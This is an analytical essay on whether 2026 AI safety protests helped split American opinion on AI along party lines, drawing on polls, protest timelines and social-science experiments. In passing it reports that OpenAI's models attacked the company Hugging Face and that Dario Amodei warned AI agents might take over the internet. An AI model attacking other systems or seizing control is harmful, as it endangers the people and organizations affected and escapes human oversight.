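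Studies of real protests do include politicians' reactions, but they have trouble separating the effect of those reactions from the effect of the protests themselves. Within days of the first Floyd protests, Trump was attacking rioters in Minneapolis and Democratic leaders were calling for police reform. Some of the shift among strong Democrats could have come from following those leaders. The Tea Party study partly solves this problem by comparing rainy and dry districts, where people heard the same national politicians but local rallies differed in size. Using that method on AI would require rallies in hundreds of towns on the same day, far more than AI protesters have ever organized.

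## Have AI protests marked the issue as belonging to one side?

People can agree with a cause and still avoid it because they don't want to resemble its campaigners. Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *The ironic impact of activists* by studying reactions to feminists and environmentalists. If the public reacts to AI protesters in the same way, the protesters' image could matter as much as their demands.

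### The stereotype of an activist

Bashir and colleagues first asked Canadian students and Americans recruited online to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, sums up the person they described as eccentric, militant and unhygienic. The most common descriptions of environmentalists included "tree-hugger" and "hippie" (Sightline, 2013).

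In one of the main experiments, students read about either a "typical" feminist, who took part in rallies, or an "atypical" one, who held social events to raise money. They then read an article about the obstacles women face, supposedly by the same feminist, and said whether they intended to do things such as join a women's rights initiative. Students who had read about the typical feminist thought her more militant and eccentric, and were less willing to act. A similar experiment on 140 Americans, about an environmentalist, had much the same result. It also suggested that people were less inspired by the typical environmentalist partly because they didn't want to associate with him.

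The stereotypes may not have caused the reluctance. A student who found the article irritating could have decided afterward that its author was militant. The two feminists also used different tactics, so some readers may have disliked rallies rather than the kind of person who attends them. An experiment with only 140 people also tends to overestimate any effect it finds.

Bashir and colleagues did not study political parties. "Militant" and "eccentric" could describe an activist of any politics, so AI protesters who seemed merely odd might put off Democrats and Republicans equally. Protesters who seemed like hippies would probably put off Republicans more, because the word describes someone on the left. SPSP, the professional society for personality and social psychologists, cites later research by Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel (2023) and suggests that movements can benefit from positive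 stereotypes of activists.

### Small protests about a single danger

In March 2026, Stop the AI Race protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about the processors that run AI. The protesters made the modest demand that the heads of AI companies promise to pause development if everyone else did too.

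Some AI-generated coverage of the protest showed a different scene, with a dense crowd and a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. Anyone who saw only that picture might have taken the protesters for left-wing activists.

The word "militant" better describes some other people connected with the cause. Members of Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience, faced trial for blocking the doors of OpenAI's office. According to Techdirt, callers told police in November 2025 that one of the defendants had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

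According to Transformer, people who work on AI quickly condemned the attack, while many people outside the field cheered it online. That split had no obvious connection to political party, so violence could badly damage the cause without making it look left-wing.

Protests about AI risk were still small in September, when the danger was front-page news. On September 17 a few dozen people marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's office and then to City Hall, where they asked officials to declare an emergency over AI. They passed a technology conference that drew more than 40,000 people that week, according to a *New York Post* report quoted in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026).

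### Climate groups and unions join in

Later that month, climate campaigners held a series of protests during New York's annual Climate Week. The organizers of the *Unplug AI Week of Action* called Big Tech "a climate villain". They objected to data centers' use of water and fossil fuels, and to AI companies replacing workers. Outside OpenAI's New York office, they planned to protest against the company's "support for authoritarian leaders", and pointed out that one of its executives, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC. A Republican who wanted safety tests for AI would have had to join a crowd that was also protesting against the president.

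The largest coordinated American protest of the year took place on October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. The nonprofit Irreplaceable organized the protest. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor union leaders had launched the group in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". In Boston, students called for a national freeze on AI development and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

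Most of the groups behind the walkout were left-wing, although neither of its demands is especially so. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners. A few, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI. Most of the others are progressive groups known for other causes, including Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (climate), National Nurses United (labor) and Schools Drop ICE (immigration). The organizers quoted five current or former employees and executives of AI companies on the dangers of AI. The only two politicians they quoted were Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

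Irreplaceable advertised walkouts in conservative states, with sites in Arkansas, Oklahoma, Louisiana and a small city in Georgia. But 19 of the 22 sites on its sign-up page, which was probably incomplete, were colleges, and many conservatives regard student protest as left-wing whatever it is about.

On November 21 PauseAI held what it called its largest rally yet, with around 1,000 people. On December 5 hundreds marched through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Extinction Rebellion, the climate group whose roadblocks brought parts of London to a halt in 2019, organized the march with a newer group called Pull the Plug. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

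| Organizers | Main demand | Other subjects they raised |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race, March | Companies should promise to pause if all the others do | Few |
| Unplug AI, September | A halt to new data centers | Climate, water, energy bills, jobs, AI in schools, Trump's donors |
| Irreplaceable, October | A national freeze on AI development | The power of technology companies; water, on protesters' signs |
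| PauseAI, November | A moratorium until there are verifiable safety measures and democratic controls | Few |
| Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, December | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI | Data centers, climate, copyright, surveillance, harm to women and minorities |

None of these organizers made military uses of AI a main demand.

The table includes both narrow campaigns and broad coalitions, but the two overlap, so a group that keeps its own message narrow can still become associated with its allies' other causes. Stop the AI Race kept to one subject in March. In October it was a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout, and one of its organizers spoke at the San Francisco rally, where protesters held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

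Supporters of a broad movement think this is worth it. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that talk among rich men in San Francisco about extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers could. Turnouts so far don't clearly support him, since a broad coalition has not yet produced large crowds. Only about two dozen people came to Irreplaceable's rally outside OpenAI's office, no more than came to the narrower protest in March, and PauseAI's rally in November was larger than the broad London march two weeks later. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the events also differed in timing, publicity and much else.

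### Religious, conservative and nonpartisan critics

Many people who worry about AI are not on the left and have not joined these marches. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, a large and mostly conservative American Protestant denomination, passed a resolution on AI in 2023 that emphasized human dignity. In 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in favor of useful AI tools but against building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and nobody can control.

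Some well-known figures on the right have backed a demand nearly as strict as any the protesters have made. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed it.

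These critics use sermons, open letters, talk shows and bills in state legislatures more than marches. Opposition to AI could therefore look like a left-wing cause even if it were evenly spread between left and right, because photographs of a protest reach more people than the text of a letter. The religious groups that do march may not change that impression much. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) cited the pope's encyclical when it invited people to the London march, but Green Christian is an environmental group, and it also complained about data centers and AI's environmental effects.

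A few organizations try to stay out of party politics or to work with both sides. PauseAI asks for one thing, which people of any party can support. McCoy's job title at Humans First is "Head of Left Coalition", which implies that the group also expects allies elsewhere. The older network of AI safety researchers and donors was also hard to place politically, and its image problem was not partisan because people on both sides distrusted it. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. According to Transformer, a former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington thinks "they are the devil", while people in Silicon Valley see them as just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a progressive senator.

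### How conservatives described the protests

Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), published on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, covers the September march in San Francisco. In the version Welborn reposted on HotAir, another conservative site, Eastman compares the marchers' warnings to earlier "mass hysteria events" promoted by "leftists and their media minions". Eastman adds that the organized message and custom T-shirts do not look like the work of a grassroots movement.

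A few dozen people asked a city to declare an emergency and said little about left-wing politics. A conservative blog still placed them on the left by linking their warnings to other alarms that its readers already associated with the left. The post shows that someone described the protesters this way, but not that the description persuaded anyone, since the blog's readers may well have held the same opinion before reading it.

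Conservatives had also compared AI warnings to climate change warnings before the fall protests. By June the newsletter The Dossier had published *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom*. On September 14 Trump wrote that the people who warn about AI and complain about data centers were the same ones who had warned about climate change (Eastman, 2026, *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*). A week later, Eastman's post about the march linked its words about mass hysteria to that earlier post, applying to protesters a description that Trump had used first.

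Trump was reacting mainly to the heads of AI companies. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) names Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk as the leaders whose calls for more oversight he was rejecting. He argued that regulation would help China, that no industry had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt it, and that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. He also dismissed public opposition to data centers, which includes many Republicans, but did not cite marches among his reasons for rejecting oversight.

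Trump nevertheless described the danger in party terms. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put it in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. As the insiders' warnings spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. All of these attacks were aimed at executives, donors and officials, so an AI safety movement that had never held a march would have been just as open to them.

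No Republican leader appears to have used the protests as a reason to reject AI regulation. But the fall protests may have made Trump's claim that AI's critics were the same people who had warned about climate change more convincing. The claim was easy to dismiss when he made it, because he was responding to a call from technology executives. Five weeks later, climate activists and their allies led walkouts across the country. Climate groups have a sincere reason to care about AI, since many data centers run on fossil fuels, but a Republican who had doubted Trump's claim could now find some evidence for it.

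### Did the gap open before the protests?

If protests divided the parties over AI, the gap between them should have grown after the protests, and most after the largest ones. Putting the year's events in order gives a rough test of this.

| Date, 2026 | Protests | Politics, news and polls |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stop the AI Race, up to about 200 people | |
| July | | OpenAI models attack the AI company Hugging Face |
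| Sept. 8–12 | | Insiders warn of extinction; Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| Sept. 14 | | Trump calls AI risk a hoax |
| By Sept. 15 | | YouGov has found a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in worry about extinction |
| Sept. 17 | A few dozen people in San Francisco | |
| Sept. 18–21 | Unplug AI begins in New York | YouGov finds a 24-point party gap in calling AI's risks very serious |
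| Sept. 24–28 | Unplug AI ends | AP-NORC finds a gap of about 25 points on AI's speed |
| Oct. 20 | Irreplaceable, 50 cities and campuses | |
| Nov. 21 | PauseAI, about 1,000 people | |
| Dec. 5 | London, hundreds of people | |

Pollsters had measured much of the shift by mid-September, before the walkout and the November and December marches, so those protests can't have caused that part of it. The largest, most coordinated and most visibly left-wing American protest of the year also came after pollsters had found gaps of 17 to 25 points.

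The earlier protests were probably too small to have marked the issue as belonging to one side. YouGov found that worry about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026. If about a quarter of American adults are liberals, that rise represents roughly 12 million people. A protest of 200 people could have influenced that many only through news coverage, and AI was constantly in the news for other reasons.

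Opinion also changed in different groups from those the association argument predicts. If conservatives had come to see worry about AI as left-wing, their worry should have fallen, as concern about Zika did among readers who disliked environmentalists. It hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. The clearest fall on the right is in Pew's figures, where Republicans' concern about AI in daily life dropped between 2023 and June 2025, before any of the 2026 protests.

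The attack on Altman's home allows a more direct comparison because it happened between two Annenberg surveys, the first ending on March 20 and the second beginning on June 16. Reporters linked the attack to fear of AI, and many Americans could have read about it before the second survey. The partisan gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 24 points to 22. The attack did not visibly widen that gap, though few of those surveyed may have heard about PauseAI's connection to the suspect.

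### What else could have caused it

Trump's attacks on September 14 came between the spring and fall polls on the speed of AI development, and shortly before two polls that found wide party gaps. Evidence on climate change also suggests that a clear signal from a party's leader can divide the parties. But the attacks can't explain the gap between liberals and conservatives that YouGov had already published by the next day. Trump's earlier support for the industry might explain it, although many Republicans did not know his position.

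Democrats' distrust of a government run by Trump could have made them more worried about AI. This explanation fits the sharp fall in their confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. But it can't account for the whole rise in their concern, because most of the increase Pew measured came by 2023, when Biden was president.

Republicans give more weight to competition with China. That could easily widen the gap between the parties on whether AI is developing too fast, but it is a poor explanation for a gap in fear of extinction. Opposition to data centers grew by similar amounts in both parties between spring and summer, so it is a poor explanation for any widening.

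AI incidents and warnings from company insiders probably did more than protests to raise concern. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slowdown and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. News like this should worry people in both parties, unless they hear about it from different sources or distrust the people giving the warning. Republicans had some reason to distrust Amodei's company, Anthropic, because the Trump administration had tried to label it a security risk and had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

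These causes are hard to separate because insiders spoke out, the president attacked them and pollsters asked their questions all within about two weeks. YouGov's figures by party from September 18–21 could reflect all of these events, as well as years of slower change. The September 17 march is the least likely explanation, if only because it involved a few dozen people and few others can have noticed it.

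### What the timing can't rule out

The test is good evidence that the late protests didn't cause the early shift, but it can't rule out an effect from protest in general. Small protests may have influenced journalists and politicians, who noticed them when most voters did not. By September 2026, activists had also campaigned on AI risk for several years, and no poll can separate the effect of their marches from that of their articles, lobbying and podcasts.

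Conservatives' steady level of worry could also hide a partisan effect. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became far more capable, and its makers said publicly that it might kill everyone. Conservatives might have become more worried, as liberals did, if they hadn't associated the warnings with the left. If their worry would otherwise have risen from 45% to 55%, for example, the association would have prevented a 10-point increase, though the polls would show almost no change. Trump's influence could have had the same effect, so even a difference that large wouldn't show that protesters were responsible.

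September's polls also can't show what happened after the October walkout, when protests became larger and more closely associated with the left. Pollsters would need to repeat the same questions and break down the results by party. By early 2027, Democratic committee chairs may already be holding hearings on AI, so a wider partisan gap in polls taken then could come from the hearings as easily as from the marches. The London march is unlikely to affect American opinion much, since few Americans will have heard of it.

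## What can campaigners do, and what does keeping quiet cost?

People who want AI rules disagree about how to get them without creating a partisan divide, and about how much to give up to avoid one. Some would keep the issue quiet and work with officials. Others would protest but talk only about AI. Still others would unite everyone with a grievance against the industry in one broad movement. A few would accept having a single party champion the cause.

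### Working quietly with officials

Besides fearing that other causes would take over a movement, Leicht prefers experts to crowds because useful rules for AI change as the technology does. A movement needs a simple demand, and its members may see any change to that demand as a betrayal. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would by now be asking for something unworkable. Campaigners for road safety could move on from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht would rather have small groups that each speak for particular people about a particular problem. One example is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

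Quiet work has helped to produce a bipartisan bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their view that such a policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. On July 23 they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would put the development of the most advanced AI under federal oversight. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, one of those Democrats, Scott Peters, credits researchers and civil society groups with helping to improve the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes objections to the draft from people who want the states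 to lead, a separate dispute from the one between the parties.

Working quietly does not reliably prevent a partisan divide. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, even though no mass movement had demanded the order. Officials serve presidents, so advice that reaches only one administration can become associated with that president's party even without public protest.

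Keeping an issue obscure also helps people who already have access to policymakers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) argues that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions decide the policy. The publication Transformer criticizes AI safety advocates for working behind closed doors, which it says left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to fill.

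### Protesting about one thing

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. Under its proposal, organizations would take no position on other subjects and would endorse candidates only over AI safety, if at all. The more public a campaigner's role, the less they would say about their other causes.

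Campaigners give up little by following these rules, and the Zika experiment supports them. However, even a group that follows them has to make demands, and the essay concedes that regulating technology companies sounds left-wing while beating China sounds right-wing. The group also cannot stop a broader coalition from marching a week later, or a president from describing both crowds as the same people.

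One reader who replied to the essay thinks that keeping away from the left has already done harm. The reader argues that if people worried about AI had belonged to the left, they would have been warier of commercial motives, and fewer would have gone to work for the companies now racing each other. That is hard to test, but a group that avoids every other cause does lose contact with people who could have told it something useful about fighting large companies.

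### Building a broad movement

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners should take "side roads" to reach it. He would start with parents worried about their children and neighbors worried about a data center. In an early example from February 2026, an estimated 300 people, including illustrators and environmentalists, joined a London march that PauseAI helped organize.

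There is some evidence that warnings of extinction alone move few people to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 14, compared with 38 for harm to relationships, 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harm. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the index probably rates the harms relative to one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of 1,063 people, existential risk was also the weakest theme.

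The trial's headline results compare harms but not supporters of different parties, so the message that mobilizes the most people could also be the one that divides them most. Americans' views of data centers differ more by party on the environment than on energy costs, so an American campaign that copied the winning message from the British trial might attract mostly Democrats.

Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. This doesn't contradict the ranking, because people can feel threatened without being willing to act.

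An American version of the trial would need to be large. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted for about 1,600 participants in experiments with eight conditions each. Even if all were American, only about 100 Republicans would see each message, and a comparison of two groups that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

Leicht's main objection to a broad movement is that if most members join because of concerns about water and jobs, politicians can satisfy them by restricting data centers and do nothing about dangerous models. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht also expects the popular case against AI to become tied to whatever fights dominate politics at the time, including the left's opposition to Trump.

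### Accepting one party as champion

Both parties can approve of a bill without either working to pass it. A party that has adopted a cause has a reason to spend time, money and favors on it. Even in the minority, it can hold the cause's opponents to account and pass laws in the states it governs. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) complained in March that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI and called for more to do so.

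The Democrats might not be reliable champions, even though they are the obvious candidates. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that party strategists advised Democrats running in 2026 not to antagonize pro-AI interests. A party can also take a cause for granted when its supporters won't vote for anyone else, so campaigners who would never vote Republican have little leverage over Democrats.

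The Green New Deal, a climate and jobs plan that Democrats promoted from late 2018, shows how quickly a policy can lose support on one side when the other champions it. Rode and Ditto (2021) cite research in which conservatives, especially those who followed conservative media, turned against the plan while liberals supported it more. Trump could also veto a Democratic AI law until January 2029, and Congress could then pass it only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

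### Getting a vote, and winning it

Whether a divided cause is worse off than an ignored one depends on two chances:

chance of a law = chance of reaching the agenda × chance of passing once there

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bill both parties quietly tolerate has a 0.05 chance of reaching the agenda in the next few years, and a 0.6 chance of passing if it does. A prominent bill that divides the parties has a 0.5 chance of reaching the agenda, but only a 0.15 chance of passing if it does. The third row adds the case campaigners would like.

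| | Reaches the agenda | Passes once there | Becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and shared | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Prominent and divided | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Prominent and shared | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Here the divided bill is two and a half times as likely to become law as the quiet one. The quiet bill becomes the more likely of the two if the divided bill's chance of passing falls below 0.06, because 0.5 × 0.06 is 0.03, the quiet bill's chance of becoming law. A strict bill's chance of passing could easily fall that low in a Senate where most bills need 60 votes.

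The calculation also treats all laws as equally good, which Leicht would dispute. If every law passed quietly reduced the risk of catastrophe, but only a third of those passed amid a public fight did, the divided route's chance of producing a useful law would be 0.025, slightly lower than the quiet route's 0.03.

The third row matters most if AI is going to reach the agenda anyway. Campaigners then can't keep the issue quiet, and the choice is between 0.3 and 0.075. As AI gets more attention from other sources, the case for silence weakens and a campaign stands to lose more by driving away one party.

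### Laws that one party can undo

Campaigners need laws that survive a change of government. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, passed with no Republican votes. In July 2025 a Republican Congress and President Trump cut it back. Their law ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects, but kept support for nuclear power and batteries.

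The people who wrote the Inflation Reduction Act had hoped that factories in Republican districts would protect it. In 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of its energy credits. But in the final vote, only two House Republicans opposed the bill that cut them.

Repeal can change the ranking in the invented example. If a shared law has a 0.9 chance of lasting ten years, the quiet route has a 0.027 chance of producing one that lasts (0.03 × 0.9). The divided route matches or beats that only if its laws have at least a 0.36 chance of lasting, since 0.075 × 0.36 is also 0.027.

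Some one-party laws last. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed without Republican votes, and it survived in 2017 when an attempt to repeal much of it failed by one vote in the Senate. Millions of people would have lost health insurance under the repeal, so the law had obvious defenders. An AI safety law would have fewer, because nobody could point to the disaster it prevented.

Senate rules might give an AI law some protection from repeal. The Inflation Reduction Act consisted largely of taxes and spending, which the Senate can pass or repeal by a simple majority under a special budget procedure. A licensing system for AI models would normally need 60 votes to pass and 60 to repeal. However, a hostile president could leave such a law in place and barely enforce it.

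### Can the right messenger prevent a divide?

Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested whether conservative messengers could win over Republicans on climate change outside the laboratory. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, the researchers spent a month in summer 2019 showing online videos to people in randomly chosen zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical academic and a former Republican congressman. Each person saw about seven videos.

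Afterward the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas that had received the videos. The results for both parties allow a comparison of the gap:

| | Republicans, no videos | Republicans, videos | Democrats, no videos | Democrats, videos | Gap, no videos | Gap, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% | 54 | 53 |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% | 57 | 56 |

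Belief was higher among both Republicans and Democrats who received the videos. The difference was almost as large for Democrats as for Republicans, so the gap between the parties was nearly the same with or without the videos. The researchers attribute the overall effect mainly to Republicans, who showed the largest difference. Among Republicans who received the videos, 41% thought warming would harm future generations, compared with 25% of those who didn't.

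With about 270 Republicans in each group, the margin of error is around 8 points, so the 7-point difference on whether warming is real could be due to chance. The experiment didn't measure how long the effects lasted. Grist adds that the advertising targeted conservatives in the middle of the range of climate beliefs, who are easier to persuade than firm skeptics.

Conservative speakers didn't put off Democrats, which is encouraging for AI campaigners. A general or a pastor who warns about AI may gain Republican listeners without losing Democratic ones. But the result is also a reason not to expect too much, because climate change had divided the parties for years by 2019 and a month of videos barely changed that.

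Campaigners could also ask politicians of both parties to endorse a proposal. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) varied the strength of the arguments on each side and gave people no party cues, cues from polarized parties or cues from parties that were not polarized. People followed their own party when the parties were polarized, even if the other side had the stronger argument, but tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties were not polarized.

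The study examined how partisans responded to each party's position. It suggests that endorsements from both parties would help mainly by letting people judge a proposal on its merits, which would do little for a campaign with weak arguments.

Battiston and colleagues tested messages about AI without party labels. A fictional politician's warning about AI and jobs made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to want the government to intervene, but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. An optimistic statement and a balanced one each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. So the loss of support that the researchers blame on politicizing AI came only from the optimistic and balanced messages.

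The effects did not differ significantly by ideology. This fits the idea that messages about AI divide people only once they are linked to a party, but none of the messages in the experiment were. The effects on policy views had disappeared by a follow-up about two months later. Although 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, only about 3% did, which is a good reason to distrust any measure of what people say they will do.

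### Is quiet still possible?

Leicht first warned against a popular movement in September 2025, when few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. Since then, AI companies and their critics have spent heavily on elections, OpenAI's models have attacked another company, and the president has called the danger a hoax. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, ChinaTalk's interview with Leicht, the host opens by remarking that the salience of AI felt very different from six months earlier.

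Protest groups are one of the smallest sources of publicity for AI, so campaigners can no longer keep the whole subject out of party politics by not protesting. They can still keep parts of it quiet, such as who qualifies as an independent evaluator of AI models, or how many days a company has to report an accident. Few reporters will write about these details, and Republican and Democratic staff could agree on them even while their leaders fight publicly over AI.

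An organization can also stay quiet while others march. It might benefit from the radical flank effect, but Leicht points out that this works only if people can tell moderates and radicals apart. That is difficult in AI safety, where groups may share donors. A policy institute that wants Republicans to trust it might therefore have to avoid both attending and funding protests.

Keeping quiet also has drawbacks once the argument has started. A Republican senator who hears about AI only from the White House, the industry and left-wing protesters has little political cover for supporting safety rules. Calls from worried constituents, churches or local police chiefs would provide some. Someone has to organize those calls, but that doesn't require a march.

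### Three things to track

To track whether the parties are moving apart, campaigners could pay a pollster to ask the same few questions every three months, in the same words and order, and report the results by party. At least one question should describe a law the campaigners want. For example, Penta Group's *Both parties agree on AI, just not why* lists a 12-point gap on requiring safety reviews before companies release new models.

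The samples would need to be larger than usual. If each poll includes 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, the gap has to change by about 9 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a change of 5 points takes about 1,500 people from each party. Interviewing the same people each time would reduce the number needed.

The party mix of a bill's sponsors is easy to track because Congress publishes it, and it can change before voters' views do. The FRONTIER Act's three Republican and three Democratic sponsors are a useful starting point, but sponsors sometimes recruit in pairs to keep a bill balanced, so an even split may hide a lack of wider Republican support. A better warning sign would be a Republican withdrawing, or a new version of the bill attracting only Democrats. Committee votes will be more informative than sponsorship, if the bill gets that far.

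The third measurement is which party the public associates with the protesters. A pollster could ask whether people who protest about AI are mostly Democrats, mostly Republicans or a mixture, with "no idea" as a fourth option. The most important result would be the share of Republicans who answer "mostly Democrats". If most people answer "no idea", the protests can't yet have tied the cause to one party in the public's mind.

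These measurements are more useful together. If the gap widens while few people can guess the protesters' politics, the cause is probably something else, such as what party leaders are saying. If more Republicans start to see the protesters as Democrats, and the gap then widens among people who have noticed the protests, campaigners would have reason to suspect that their own image is the cause. They would need to take the first measurements before the new Congress meets in January, because hearings on AI could also begin to change the results.
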